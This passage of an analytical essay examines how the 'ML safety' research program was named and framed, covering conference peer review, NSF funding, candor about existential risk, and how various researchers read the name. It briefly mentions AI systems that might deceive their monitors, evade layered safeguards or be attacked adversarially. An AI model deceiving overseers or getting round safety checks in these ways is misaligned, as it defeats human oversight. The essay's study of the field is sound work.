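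Other safety researchers went the opposite way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how they built a "parallel universe for knowledge creation", in which young researchers can find training and funding and publish work without going through academia. Hendrycks and Woodside instead wanted safety researchers to adopt machine-learning customs, including the need to convince anonymous reviewers. They thought newcomers needed harsh comments from strangers, and that authors wrote better papers when they expected such comments.

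This is good evidence that the program was designed for conferences. It does not yet show that the name was.

### The 2014 experiment

Hendrycks and Woodside did not think reviewers were good judges. They complained that reviewers preferred complicated methods to simple ones that worked, and that best-paper awards meant very little. Their most striking evidence was an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence, the program chairs that year, picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees, and 166 papers completed the process. They later reanalyzed the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021).

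Hendrycks and Woodside reported that each committee rejected 57 percent of the papers the other had accepted. If the committees had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5 percent.

The 57 percent is an early estimate from a guest blog post, Price's *The NIPS Experiment* (2014). Bloggers knew that the committees had disagreed about 43 papers, but not how many each had accepted. Lawrence later explained in a talk, *Peer Review and The NIPS Experiment*, that they used the acceptance rate of the whole conference, 22.5 percent. At that rate, each committee would have accepted about 37 of the 166 papers. If the 43 disagreements were split evenly, each committee would have rejected 21.5 of the 37 papers the other accepted, or about 57 percent.

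The committees had in fact accepted 43 and 44 papers and agreed on 22 of them, so each rejected about half of the other's choices. The four program chairs of NeurIPS 2021 repeated the experiment with 882 papers and got almost the same result, 50.6 percent (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Hendrycks and Woodside's figure was a little high, but these results still support their point.

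Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement came from. They wrote the score that reviewer j gives to paper i as

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here f_i is the part of the score on which reviewers agree, b_j is how generous reviewer j is, and ε_ij is that reviewer's personal opinion of this paper. After differences in generosity were removed, shared judgment accounted for a variance of 1.28 and personal opinion for 1.27, or about half of the remaining variation in scores.

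This is evidence of noise, not of bias, and the experiments cannot show whether reviewers treated safety papers unfairly. If all reviewers disliked talk of AGI equally, their dislike would lower f_i, which represents the paper's quality in the model, and both committees would agree in rejecting the paper. If only some reviewers disliked it, the effect would be mixed in with every other difference of taste.

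Noise in reviewing may even help an unpopular subject. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that variation between committees can keep a particular type of paper from being consistently discriminated against. An author who gets a hostile reviewer can also try again, and more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 eventually appeared in other good venues. But many decisions are close, which gives authors a reason to remove anything that might irritate a reviewer. Changing a word takes almost no effort, so it could be worth doing even if it seldom helps.

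### Whether the name helps papers through review

One could argue that the organizers chose "ML safety" for the sake of reviewers as follows:

1. Reviewers decide what the leading conferences publish.
2. Reviewers distrust talk of AGI.
3. A name that ties safety to familiar machine-learning topics lowers this distrust.
4. So the name "ML safety" helps safety papers get published.

Reviewers mostly decide which papers a conference accepts. Area chairs and program chairs have the final say, but they are researchers too, and they rely on the reviews. Workshop organizers set their own topics and choose which papers to accept, so Hendrycks and his colleagues only had to persuade NeurIPS to host their workshop.

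If the name ever got the program past a skeptical committee, it probably did so with the NeurIPS workshop. But Hendrycks announced that half of the workshop's prize money would go to authors who explained how their work related to existential risk and engaged with existing arguments about it, and NeurIPS hosted the event anyway. It is unclear whether the organizers were as open about this in their proposal to the conference, so the decision to host the workshop is only weak evidence about whether the name mattered.

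The claim that reviewers distrust talk of AGI is plausible, because many machine-learning researchers disliked such talk in conversation and probably disliked it when reviewing too. But the evidence about reviewing is mostly personal experience. Hendrycks relied on his own six years in the field, and the academics who told Hobbhahn that safety work might be hard to publish were describing a fear. Hendrycks and Woodside did not quote a hostile review or mention a rejected paper when they discussed how researchers felt about safety.

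Reviews that reveal a prejudice would be hard to find even if they were common, because they are most likely to be reviews of rejected papers. NeurIPS published the reviews of all the papers it accepted in 2021, but it published reviews of rejected papers only if their authors asked.

A conference could test for prejudice by sending two versions of the same paper to different committees, with a paragraph about existential risk in only one version. If committees disagreed as often as Beygelzimer and colleagues found, the test would need roughly 700 papers to detect a fall in the acceptance rate from 25 to 20 percent. NeurIPS accepted only about fifty safety papers in 2021.

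The 2021 review form gives some reason to doubt that the conference as an institution was hostile. Every reviewer had to say whether the authors had adequately addressed the "potential negative societal impact" of their work, so an author who warned of serious harm was answering a question the conference had asked. Reviewers disagreed, though, about which papers were worrying. When two committees independently judged the same set of papers, one flagged 23 for ethics review and the other 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists.

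The phrase "AI safety" was acceptable at NeurIPS, whose program chairs listed it in the *Call For Papers* (2021) as an example of the "social aspects of machine learning". They also welcomed work that did not fit existing categories. They published the list months before the first version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Hendrycks and Woodside later reproduced it to show how few of the conference's topics concerned safety.

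A place on the list only meant that the topic was within the conference's scope, and reviewers could still give such papers low scores. The heading was also arguably a poor fit for much of the program. A researcher who makes image classifiers harder to fool would probably prefer a reviewer who specializes in deep learning to one who studies the social effects of technology. "ML safety" does sound more technical than "AI safety", but it was not on the list, and an author who wanted technical reviewers could present the paper as deep learning without a new name for the field.

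Reviewers also judge papers one at a time. NeurIPS did not tell them who the authors were, though they might come across a preprint with names on it. A reviewer could read a paper on anomaly detection without learning that its author considered it part of ML safety, or had ever thought about extinction. Autocast, the benchmark behind the forecasting competition, appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, and a reviewer could assess it simply as a test of how well models predict events. The program's name would affect a reviewer's decision only if the authors mentioned it.

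In one well-known case, the organizers of NeurIPS pointed out in 2000 that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" or "Bayesian networks" were more likely to be accepted. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, three Microsoft researchers who still believed in neural networks, recount this in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). They reported an error rate of 0.4 percent on handwritten digits, the best result they knew of.

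That record did not make neural networks fashionable again. Some researchers began to call the subject "deep learning" a few years later, and the new name may have helped. But most of the field took up neural networks only after 2012, when one won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The old term became respectable because the method worked. In a later sample of submissions to AI conferences, words related to neural networks were associated with acceptance, and words related to logic and knowledge-based systems were associated with rejection.

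The correlation in 2000 doesn't prove that the words did any harm. Reviewers may have disliked the method, or the papers may have been worse. Changing the title would have solved neither problem, since the paper would still have been about neural networks. Similarly, if a reviewer thinks research on power-seeking AI is science fiction, calling it "ML safety" will not make it look like research on image classifiers.

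Usefulness seems to have mattered for alignment too. *Diary of a Doomer*, an essay by someone who spent twelve years arguing about AI risk, says the field eventually became interested in alignment because its methods were of practical use for large language models. On this account, other researchers took up alignment without a new name and without accepting the arguments about existential risk.

The name may still have helped a little, mainly by attracting people to workshops and courses they would have ignored under another title. It probably had very little effect on the review of individual papers.

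### Grant reviewers and the National Science Foundation

Reviewers at funding agencies matter as well as those at conferences. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, government agencies provide most of the money for academic research, and students usually work on whatever their advisor has a grant for. They estimate that a doctoral student in the United States costs about $100,000 a year and that a typical computer-science grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) is very roughly $500,000. One grant can therefore determine what a student works on for an entire doctorate.

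In February 2023, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals for a new program. NSF's partners in the program were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which had also supported the Center for AI Safety. Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million for the program and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

The program's opening words closely resemble those of the 2021 paper. Hendrycks and colleagues began their abstract by observing that machine-learning systems "are rapidly increasing in size, are acquiring new capabilities", and that people increasingly used them where the stakes were high. NSF began its synopsis with AI systems that "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities, and are deployed in high-stakes settings". It then asked for systems that are robust to extreme events and for ways to monitor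 them for unsafe behavior, and robustness and monitoring are the first two areas of ML safety. Someone who helped draft the synopsis had very likely read the abstract.

But the foundation did not adopt the name. Engineers use the term "learning-enabled systems" for robots and vehicles that use machine learning, and the safety of such autonomous systems was the program's original motive, at least as some researchers in control and robotics understand it. Many likely applicants already knew the term. It also covers the whole machine, not only the model that controls it, so NSF may have chosen it simply because it was accurate.

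Applicants for these grants had to convince reviewers that their proposals fitted the foundation's description, and it would have made little difference whether they called the field ML safety, AI safety or something else. The funders' choice to work through NSF probably did more for the subject's standing than any name could. A professor could list an award as an ordinary federal grant, even though a donor worried about catastrophic risks had helped pay for it.

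In the synopsis, the foundation also wrote "artificial intelligence (AI) systems" where Hendrycks and his co-authors had written "machine learning (ML) systems" in their abstract. By then ChatGPT was three months old and "AI" was in the news every day, so the change is weak evidence of how grant reviewers would have reacted to the term in 2021. But in 2023, a cautious government agency with academic reviewers of its own evidently saw no need to avoid it.

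## Whether it was candid to leave existential risk implicit

Machine-learning researchers who took up *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* in 2021 might feel aggrieved to learn that its authors had toned down existential risk so as not to put them off. Their complaint would go roughly like this:

1. The authors' main motive was to reduce existential risk.
2. The paper left this motive mostly unstated.
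3. Many readers would have wanted to know about it.
4. So the authors misled those readers.

There is good evidence that existential risk motivated Hendrycks. In June 2022, he and Mazeika wrote that "much research on AI safety is motivated by reducing x-risk", and the only work they cited for this was *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Less is known about the motives of his three coauthors on *Unsolved Problems*. Carlini, for example, was best known for breaking defenses against adversarial examples, which are a security problem whether or not AI threatens humanity.

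Hendrycks and colleagues left their motive mostly unstated and did not mention existential risk in the abstract. This reticence was normal. In 2020 Critch and Krueger had reviewed earlier agendas and found no direct discussion of existential risk in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in the research priorities accompanying the 2015 open letter, or even in MIRI's agenda on superintelligence. But Critch and Krueger discussed it explicitly in their own document, so Hendrycks and colleagues could have been franker.

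The authors left out existential risk because they expected readers to react to it, so they could hardly claim that it made no difference to readers. Still, people can react to things that should not affect their judgment. NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers because a famous name might sway them, and perhaps talk of extinction would have distracted readers in a similar way. That is a good reason to omit it for a reader who only wants to know whether an anomaly detector works, but a poor one for someone choosing a research topic for the next five years, who needs to know why the authors think a problem is important.

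Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. Authors can leave something out without misleading anyone, but they do mislead readers if they expect them to fill the gap with a false belief. Here, that belief would be that the paper gave the authors' main reasons. Many readers probably did assume this, since researchers usually open a paper by explaining why they think its subject matters. The complaint therefore has some force, but it is milder than an accusation of lying, because the problems the paper describes, such as self-driving cars misreading unusual stop signs, are real.

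### What the authors could say in reply

Most of the problems, taken one at a time, are worth solving for ordinary reasons, which is a possible defense of leaving existential risk implicit. But an academic who knew only those reasons could not have guessed which problems the organizers cared about most. When the Center for AI Safety later tried to estimate the value of its programs, it counted research on making AI systems averse to power as 100 times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. In the 2021 paper, adversarial robustness is one of the main topics, while power-seeking gets part of a sentence.

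They could also say that all writers adapt a text to its readers. One test of whether this has gone too far is whether the writer would mind each audience reading the version written for the other. Hendrycks evidently did not mind. He published both versions under his own name, and when the organizers announced their 2022 workshop to forum readers, they linked to both the academic paper and the forum post on existential risk.

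Finally, Hendrycks explained the choice in public within weeks of the paper, which people who want to hide something don't usually do. But he explained it in a newsletter about alignment. Few of the researchers he had been trying not to alienate were likely to read it, and they would have needed some suspicion before they went looking. The explanation is good evidence of his honesty, but it did little to inform them.

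### The risk sheets

Hendrycks was much more open with researchers in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which he and Mazeika posted in June 2022. They wrote cautiously, noting that many people thought existential risk from AI improbable and citing some estimates "in the single digits over the next century". They argued that rare but severe risks deserve preparation, as the COVID-19 pandemic had shown. They then described eight "speculative" hazards, including weaponized AI, systems that deceive the people monitoring them, and a humanity so dependent on machines that it can no longer govern itself. They illustrated the last of these with the film *WALL-E*.

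In an appendix they offered an "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own papers. It has fifteen questions, of which seven ask for written answers and eight are boxes to tick. Among other things, it asks authors

- how they intend the work to reduce existential risks from advanced AI;
- in what future scenario this line of research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life;
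- whether the approach depends strongly on human reliability;
- how the work might bring existential risks closer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika called the last of these questions "red teaming", because authors have to argue against themselves. They also warned that no single answer would settle whether a paper was relevant to existential risk.

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced the Autocast benchmark, includes a completed sheet at the back. In it, Hendrycks and his co-authors answered that their work builds toward "improving institutional decision making" and directly counters highly persuasive or manipulative AI systems. They added that better decisions would make conflict less likely, and that conflict would speed up the weaponization of AI.

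Each step in that reasoning is plausible, but nobody had tested any of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika deliberately allowed for answers of this kind. They thought it simplistic to demand that every project reduce some risk directly, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or pressure to cut corners. But a great deal of useful research could qualify on these terms. The sheet has questions meant to guard against this, including one about whether the work advances general abilities such as prediction, which is awkward for a forecasting benchmark.

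Whatever the quality of the answers, the Autocast paper stated what its authors believed was at stake, so a skeptical reader could disagree with them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* included no such statement.

### The order of topics in the course

When the organizers opened their course to the public in August 2022, they said one of its purposes was to explain existential risk. They also observed that most existing material assumed a reader unusually open to the idea. They could not assume that openness in the machine-learning researchers they wanted to attract.

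The course had seven sections. It began with deep learning and the analysis of hazards in other industries, then covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and reached existential risk only in the last section. The organizers said that topics courses usually discuss the broader importance of the material at the end. In the final assignment, they encouraged students to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

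A later eight-week syllabus keeps almost the same order but raises existential risk on its first page, where the introduction says that the course emphasizes long-term, high-consequence risks and asks, "Could future AI systems pose an existential threat?" In the second week, students can choose between a technical paper on fooling reading-comprehension systems and a pair of readings that includes an essay on how AI might take over. The third week's required reading comes from *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. In the seventh week, students read *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two colleagues, which discusses extinction and permanent dystopia and describes how small incidents might escalate into catastrophes.

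That syllabus dates from 2023 or later, so it can't show how early the subject came up in the first run of the course. But given where Woodside had advertised the Scholars program and what was on its reading list, probably few of the summer 2022 students were surprised.

There is a sound teaching reason for putting existential risk last. A student who has already planted a Trojan in a network, or tried to detect one, can better judge the claim that an AI system might hide its intentions. The order may also have made students more receptive, since by the time they reached existential risk they had spent weeks working on the organizers' problems and thinking in their terms. But any course that builds toward a conclusion has this effect, and students can guard against it if they know the conclusion from the start.

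### The workshop and its prizes

The NeurIPS workshop on 9 December 2022 offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk.

The organizers adjusted their wording slightly for different readers. They announced "X-Risk Analysis Prizes" to forum readers but used the milder heading "AI Risk Analyses" in the ML Safety Newsletter. Below that heading, they still wrote that the money was for papers on reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI", so anyone who read how to win a prize would have known what the organizers were worried about.

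People who came across the workshop in other ways might not have known. The conference schedule gave only the workshop's official title, as in NeurIPS's *Morning Poster Session* (2022). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) later wrote one line about the event on its web page *Field Building*, saying that the workshop had brought researchers together "to discuss and advance the field of ML safety". A title or a single line has little room for detail, so the call for papers is better evidence of what the organizers were willing to tell participants.

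In *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, Oxford's Department of Computer Science reported that one of the best-paper awards went to Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate for work on side effects in reinforcement learning, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. They penalized an agent for its impact on its surroundings, using a measure of impact chosen so that the agent could still finish its task. The department announced the award in purely technical terms.

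It is harder to establish who won the prizes for discussing existential risk. The Center later confirmed that it had given awards to researchers who analyzed this risk in an appendix to their paper. Autocast also has its analysis in an appendix, so the main text of a paper could remain ordinary machine learning.

Most of the work at the workshop seems to have been ordinary machine learning. The newsletter *ML safety at NeurIPS and paradigmatic AI safety*, published that day, picked out more than a dozen papers. One examined whether attackers could fool language models that detect malicious software. Another found that the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, checked for only 17 concepts. The newsletter linked just one of the papers to AGI. That paper described altering a network so that a common method of visualizing what the network had learned gave false results, and the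 newsletter suggested that this might become relevant if an AGI tried to deceive its creators.

So a researcher could attend, present a paper and win a prize without mentioning extinction. But the prizes for risk analyses raise a different question about candor, because they gave a researcher who thought existential risk was nonsense a financial reason to write a page connecting it with their work. According to the forum announcement, authors only had to "engage" with the arguments, which might have left room for a critic. In the newsletter, the requirement was to explain how a paper related to reducing the risk, and it is difficult to see how someone who denied the risk could have won on that description. In 2021 the organizers had played down their own motive, and a year later they were openly paying other people to write about it.

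### Concealment, gradual introduction or a change of policy

From June 2022 the organizers spoke about existential risk to machine-learning researchers and did not keep their academic and forum texts apart, as they would have done if they had been trying to conceal their concern. Only the 2021 paper could count as concealment, and Hendrycks undermined that reading by explaining it in public almost at once.

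The organizers might have planned from the beginning to attract researchers with familiar problems and bring up extinction later. The course follows this order, and their remark about readers who were not already open to the idea suggests they had thought about it. But the workshop doesn't fit such a plan well, because a newcomer could learn about the risk prizes from the first announcement they saw. Hendrycks also gave no hint of a later stage in his 2021 explanation.

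Or they may have changed their policy during 2022 and become more open with everyone. The risk sheets, the course and the workshop all fit this explanation. The fifth version of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, posted in June 2022, the same month as *X-Risk Analysis*, fits less well. Hendrycks and his co-authors had reworded the abstract and could easily have added a sentence about existential risk, but they still did not mention it there.

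That may simply have been because Hendrycks wrote the older paper with three other people, at least two of whom worked for large companies, and he would have needed their agreement to change its stated purpose. He wrote the newer one with only Mazeika. People also rarely rethink a paper's whole aim when updating its terms.

Other documents could settle the matter. A 2021 draft or message in which the authors planned to raise existential risk once they had an audience would show that the introduction was gradual by design. A message from early 2022 in which they decided they had been too cautious would show a change of policy. The organizers' proposal to NeurIPS would also help by showing whether they were as frank with the conference as with participants. Without them, the most likely explanation seems to be a change of practice in the first half of 2022, with existential risk also introduced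 somewhat gradually within the course.

### A researcher who works on medical scanners

Suppose a researcher builds anomaly detectors for medical scanners. Her program flags unusual images, which might come from a new machine or a patient with a very rare disease, for a radiologist to check. In late 2021 she reads *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, recognizes her own subject, and starts describing her work as ML safety. A year later she finds the forum posts and learns that the same people hope anomaly detectors will catch rogue AI systems. She also reads *X-Risk Analysis*, in which Hendrycks and Mazeika imagined detectors that would continually scan hospitals for "novel biological hazards".

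If she only read the paper and carried on with her work, she has little to complain about. Her detector is as useful to patients as it was before. The authors owed her accurate technical claims and real reasons for studying the problem, and they gave her both. Readers of a scientific paper aren't generally entitled to a full account of why its authors care about the problem.

Her complaint is stronger if she changed her plans because of the paper. Say she gave up a project on faster scans to work on anomaly detection in general, since four well-known researchers had called it a priority. She relied on their judgment of what was important, but they had left out a part of their reasoning that she might have rejected. They owed her at least a sentence saying that some of them thought these problems also bore on human survival, with a reference. That sentence would have lost them some readers,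 though probably not many if it had come after the technical material.

A medical researcher with no interest in AGI would be owed more if she joined the program by speaking at its events or entering its competitions. The organizers wanted safety to become a respectable part of machine learning, and her participation would help make it look respectable. People can reasonably care what their reputation is used for, even when their work stays the same. A mathematician might study the same problem in number theory with or without a grant from the US National Security Agency, but would still want to know who was paying. The organizers therefore owed the medical researcher a clear statement of their purpose before she joined. The call for workshop papers would have given her one, and the course probably would have too.

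She might also say she was glad they had left extinction out, because she would otherwise have stopped reading and missed a subject she enjoys. In that case the omission did her no harm, but the authors could not have known this in advance, and another researcher in her position might have felt used. The complaint that the authors misled people is therefore fair only for people who changed their research or lent their names to the program because of the 2021 paper, before the organizers began to write more openly in mid-2022.

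## How researchers inside and outside the program read the name

Few of the program's students were in the position of the imaginary medical researcher. Woodside reported afterwards that 90 percent of the 63 people who finished ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022 had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety. Two-thirds had read a book on AI safety, but only a third had taken a university course in machine learning. Before applying, most of them probably knew roughly what the organizers worried about.

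Other researchers had different expectations of the name. Most who wrote down their opinions were discussing a related name, such as "AI safety" or "AGI safety", so their arguments apply to "ML safety" only where the two names are similar.

### Students and workshop authors

Every graduate of the Scholars program filled in an anonymous survey, because the last part of their stipend depended on it. Nearly all said they were interested in learning about ML safety in particular. The comments that Woodside published used both "ML safety" and "AI safety", as he did. One graduate was planning an "ML safety reading group", and another was unsure whether they were a good fit for "technical ML Safety research". A third said the course had "accelerated my knowledge of AI safety by at least 1 year".

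Woodside's own questions used the two names in loosely different ways. He asked whether graduates were taking steps toward an ML safety career and whether the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem. "ML safety" was roughly the work, and "AI safety" was the reason for doing it. One student congratulated the organizers on producing people excited about "saving the universe and doing it pragmatically". That student understood that the program was about more than improving image classifiers, but Woodside picked the comments that stood out to him, and other students may have been less excited.

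Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the program had made them think AI safety was more important, and one said less important. The 41 people who dropped out did not take this survey. Woodside also wrote that he would now assign more arguments against the case for AI risk, so the students had mostly read one side.

The $4,500 stipend mattered more to some participants than the name did. Most graduates said they would not have taken part without it, and five said it was their main reason for joining. The best evidence about the name would come from students who had never encountered effective altruism or AI safety before, but only about six graduates were in that group, and Woodside doesn't seem to have reported their answers separately.

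Researchers who submitted papers to the NeurIPS workshop left even less evidence of what they thought they had joined. Joar Skalse, one of the Oxford prizewinners, had co-written the best-known paper on inner optimization in 2019, so he already knew the organizers' concerns, but a researcher who worked on malware detection may never have thought about them.

### Alignment researchers and the easier problem

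Some alignment researchers disliked the word "safety" because an AI system can be safe just by being weak. They feared that people would build a harmless but useless AGI and believe they had solved the problem. These researchers wanted an AGI that was powerful enough to stop other people's AGIs from destroying the world and that would not kill everyone itself.

Those who followed Yudkowsky called such an AGI "safe" if releasing it carried no more than a 50 percent chance of killing over a billion people. They accepted this lenient threshold because they thought nearly all the difficulty lay in reaching it. They compared the problem to a circuit that gives the right answer 51 percent of the time, which an engineer can make very reliable by running it many times and taking the majority answer.

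The comparison depends on what the 50 percent means. Repeating a calculation helps when each run can fail independently. But if the 50 percent reflects our uncertainty about whether a design works at all, all the copies will succeed or all will fail, so repetition doesn't help.

These researchers were writing about "AI safety", but their worry applies at least as well to "ML safety", because "ML" draws attention to the systems people can experiment on now. A researcher who made an image classifier more robust in 2022 was doing ML safety by definition, whether or not the result would ever help with AGI. The organizers kept the hard problem in their own plans, giving their highest importance rating to keeping AI systems from seeking power. But they let each researcher choose an easier problem, and they accepted this in order to have many more researchers.

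One reply to the worry drew directly on the ML safety program and held that alignment is one of several layers of safety, alongside others such as monitoring, robustness and the way people deploy a system. It described safety as a continuing process that no single system could provide. Hendrycks made much the same case to technical researchers in a talk, *Surveying Safety Research Directions*. He advised them to pursue several lines of research that would each reduce the overall risk, rather than look for a "monolithic solution" to alignment or an "airtight silver bullet". Earlier in the talk he had mentioned that people might use AI to make bioweapons, and that surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. An AI system could contribute to either while doing exactly what its owner wanted, so someone who fears these outcomes has a good reason to want a broader name than "alignment".

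The critics of "safety" could accept all four layers, and at least one of them did. Even a plan that relies on a single decisive AGI needs that AGI to be robust, well monitored and secure against theft. The two sides disagreed about strategy. One expected that somebody would have to use an early AGI to prevent all later ones from doing harm. The other thought governments and large companies would stay ahead of smaller groups and could contain dangerous systems as they appeared.

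The value of layers also depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail one time in a thousand. But if a single cause defeats all of them, such as an AI clever enough to notice and evade each one, the combined system may still fail nearly one time in ten. People who expect AI systems of that kind will value layers much less than Hendrycks does, whatever the field is called.

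### "AGI safety" and the dilution complaint

Other alignment researchers liked the word "safety" but wanted "AGI" in front of it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AGI, gave three reasons for preferring "AGI safety" to "AI alignment" in *Branding*:

- Engineers, politicians and military leaders "perk up and start nodding" at the word "safety", because they know what safety engineering is. People who hear "AI alignment" for the first time don't know what it means.
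- Much of the research isn't about alignment. Some people study how to confine an AI or limit it to one task, and others forecast how the technology will develop.
- "Value alignment" is misleading even for the research it describes. Love is a human value, but nobody wants an AGI to fall in love. People want it to help humans do so.

The first two reasons support "ML safety" equally well. The second resembles the organizers' own argument for treating alignment as one of four areas. They did not want the "AGI" in Byrnes's preferred name, a term they had deliberately avoided in the 2021 paper.

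One reader of *Branding* doubted the first reason because a friend who had visited Washington reported that military leaders disliked the word "safety", since their job involves making some people unsafe. Another reader suggested that such leaders might be happy to learn how to handle a gun safely but suspect that anyone who talks about gun safety wants to ban guns. Byrnes's side also had some evidence, since the Pentagon's research agency had programs called Safe Genes and Safe Documents. Nobody had surveyed officials, so this shows only that "safety" can also put people off, for reasons unrelated to science fiction.

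Krueger complained that a broad "AI safety" had diluted the original concern about extinction, which is another reason to prefer a narrower name, although narrow names soon broaden too. He recalls in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people invented the term "alignment" for the hard problem of making an AI system that a person could safely trust, but it soon came to cover chatbots that follow instructions. A colleague who did this kind of work recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff." Krueger remarked that five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

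Some people in the field concluded that dilution is unavoidable as long as most researchers do not believe in catastrophic risk, because those researchers will either ignore a name for it or adopt the name and water it down. They thought the only lasting remedy was to persuade these researchers about the risk. "Existential" might fare a little better than "safety", but people could stretch that word too.

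There was also an argument for the word "safety". Even in its weakest sense, keeping self-driving cars from crashing, it concerns AI systems harming people in ways nobody intended. Someone who accepts that concern can regard extinction as an extreme safety hazard. Vaguer goals, such as good long-term outcomes from AI, give newcomers no such starting point, because everyone thinks their own work leads to good outcomes.

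The complaint that names get diluted therefore seems accurate but a weak reason to choose a different name. It is even weaker for "ML safety" because Hendrycks wanted a third of the field to work on safety, and most of those people would inevitably have cared about more ordinary problems than he did.

### Who counts as an alignment researcher

In 2021, Hendrycks accused alignment researchers of being territorial about their subject. He argued that safety would come from many small improvements, and that "a few card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could not produce enough of them. He asked the community to welcome very able researchers "who do not post on internet forums". He also wrote that a larger field would make safety methods cheaper, so developers would be more likely to use them.

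He later posed the charge as a question about a particular case. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that many alignment researchers admired, had tried to train a language system on examples chosen to fool it, so that it would almost never continue a story with someone getting hurt. The project fell short. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, called this "wholly unsurprising" after nearly a decade in which hundreds or even thousands of machine-learning researchers had failed at similar defenses. He noted that the best model known on ImageNet was still right less than half the time when an attacker made barely perceptible changes to the pictures.

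He added that researchers at Meta had already trained text models on examples that people wrote to fool the models. He asked whether, if Redwood's project was alignment research, the Meta researchers were doing it too, even though they did not worry about existential risk.

Hendrycks's question is hard to answer for anyone who defines the field by its members' beliefs. Two people can run almost the same experiment, and it would be odd if only one of them were doing alignment research. But their motives may affect what they do next. A researcher who wants a better chatbot can stop when the chatbot is good enough, while one who fears extinction has to ask whether the method would work on a much more capable system. The question is therefore a strong reason to include the Meta researchers' results, but a weaker reason to disregard who sets the priorities.

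Not everyone in the alignment community came to share his view. *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* is an alignment researcher's later reflection on the two fields' ontologies, the sets of concepts they use to divide up a subject. The writer once pushed alignment researchers to engage with machine learning's concepts, as Open Philanthropy had, but now considers this "a significant mistake", arguing that alignment ideas were too fragile for early exposure to machine-learning thinking. The writer still thinks machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise.

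That criticism concerns ideas and doesn't mention the name "ML safety", but if it is correct, it counts against much of what the organizers did under that name, because they wanted safety researchers to adopt machine learning's benchmarks and submit to its reviewers. It is hard to test. Ideas that nobody has criticized may survive because they are good or because nobody has checked them, and researchers can't tell which without criticizing them.

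### Machine-learning researchers who accept "safety" alone

Some machine-learning researchers are comfortable with "safety" but not with "existential safety". Krueger gives the example of Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor who was a research director alongside him at the British government's AI Safety Institute when it was new. According to Krueger, Gal called himself an AI safety researcher but not an AI existential safety researcher.

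Gal does not seem to have drawn this distinction in print, so the account relies on Krueger's memory. Gal's comments about his work are consistent with it. He specializes in Bayesian deep learning, which lets a model estimate its uncertainty and alert people when it is likely to make a mistake. In a 2019 profile, Innovators Under 35's *Yarin Gal*, he said he was satisfied when theory had far-reaching uses in the real world and "helps save human lives". The profile mentions two such uses, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

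That doesn't mean he opposes research on extinction risk. In August 2023 his group, OATML, reported on its news page that one of its doctoral students, Jan Brauner, had written an article in *TIME* about what extinction risk and present-day harms from AI have in common. A month later it announced Gal's appointment to the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. He probably would not have taken that job if he considered the whole subject disreputable.

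Gal is close to the ideal reader of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. His research on estimating when a model is likely to be wrong belongs to the program's monitoring area, and he could have called it "ML safety" without changing his views. But if Krueger is right, Gal was equally willing to say "AI safety" and had difficulty only with the word "existential". The organizers could have avoided that word without choosing "ML" over "AI".

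Other researchers objected after May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement comparing extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, replied that AI "poses many dangers to humanity but there is no existential threat". The dangers he listed included inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing, job interviews and airports. Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in a letter titled *Existential Risk?* that he respected some of the scientists who had signed. In the rest of the headline, he wrote "I Don't Get It!" and called for a conversation about realistic risks.

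Both men rejected a factual claim about extinction. They were not discussing "ML safety" or objecting to safety as a subject. A researcher who agreed with Sharkey could still work on anomaly detection, but by the summer of 2023 could easily find out that the people promoting the field of ML safety had also organized the statement.

### Safety engineers

The organizers took their risk formula and much of their vocabulary from the engineers who keep aircraft and chemical plants safe. The organizers may have been making sound use of another profession's knowledge, or they may have been borrowing its authority. Safety engineers are well placed to judge which, but most of their writing on the subject is about AI safety in general.

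In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe drew on investigators' reports of real failures to make one of the main criticisms.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. News reports focused on the software, which had not recognized a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. But the car was being tested, and everyone expected the software to make mistakes, so a human operator was sitting in it. The operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but "rarely did so", and US crash investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

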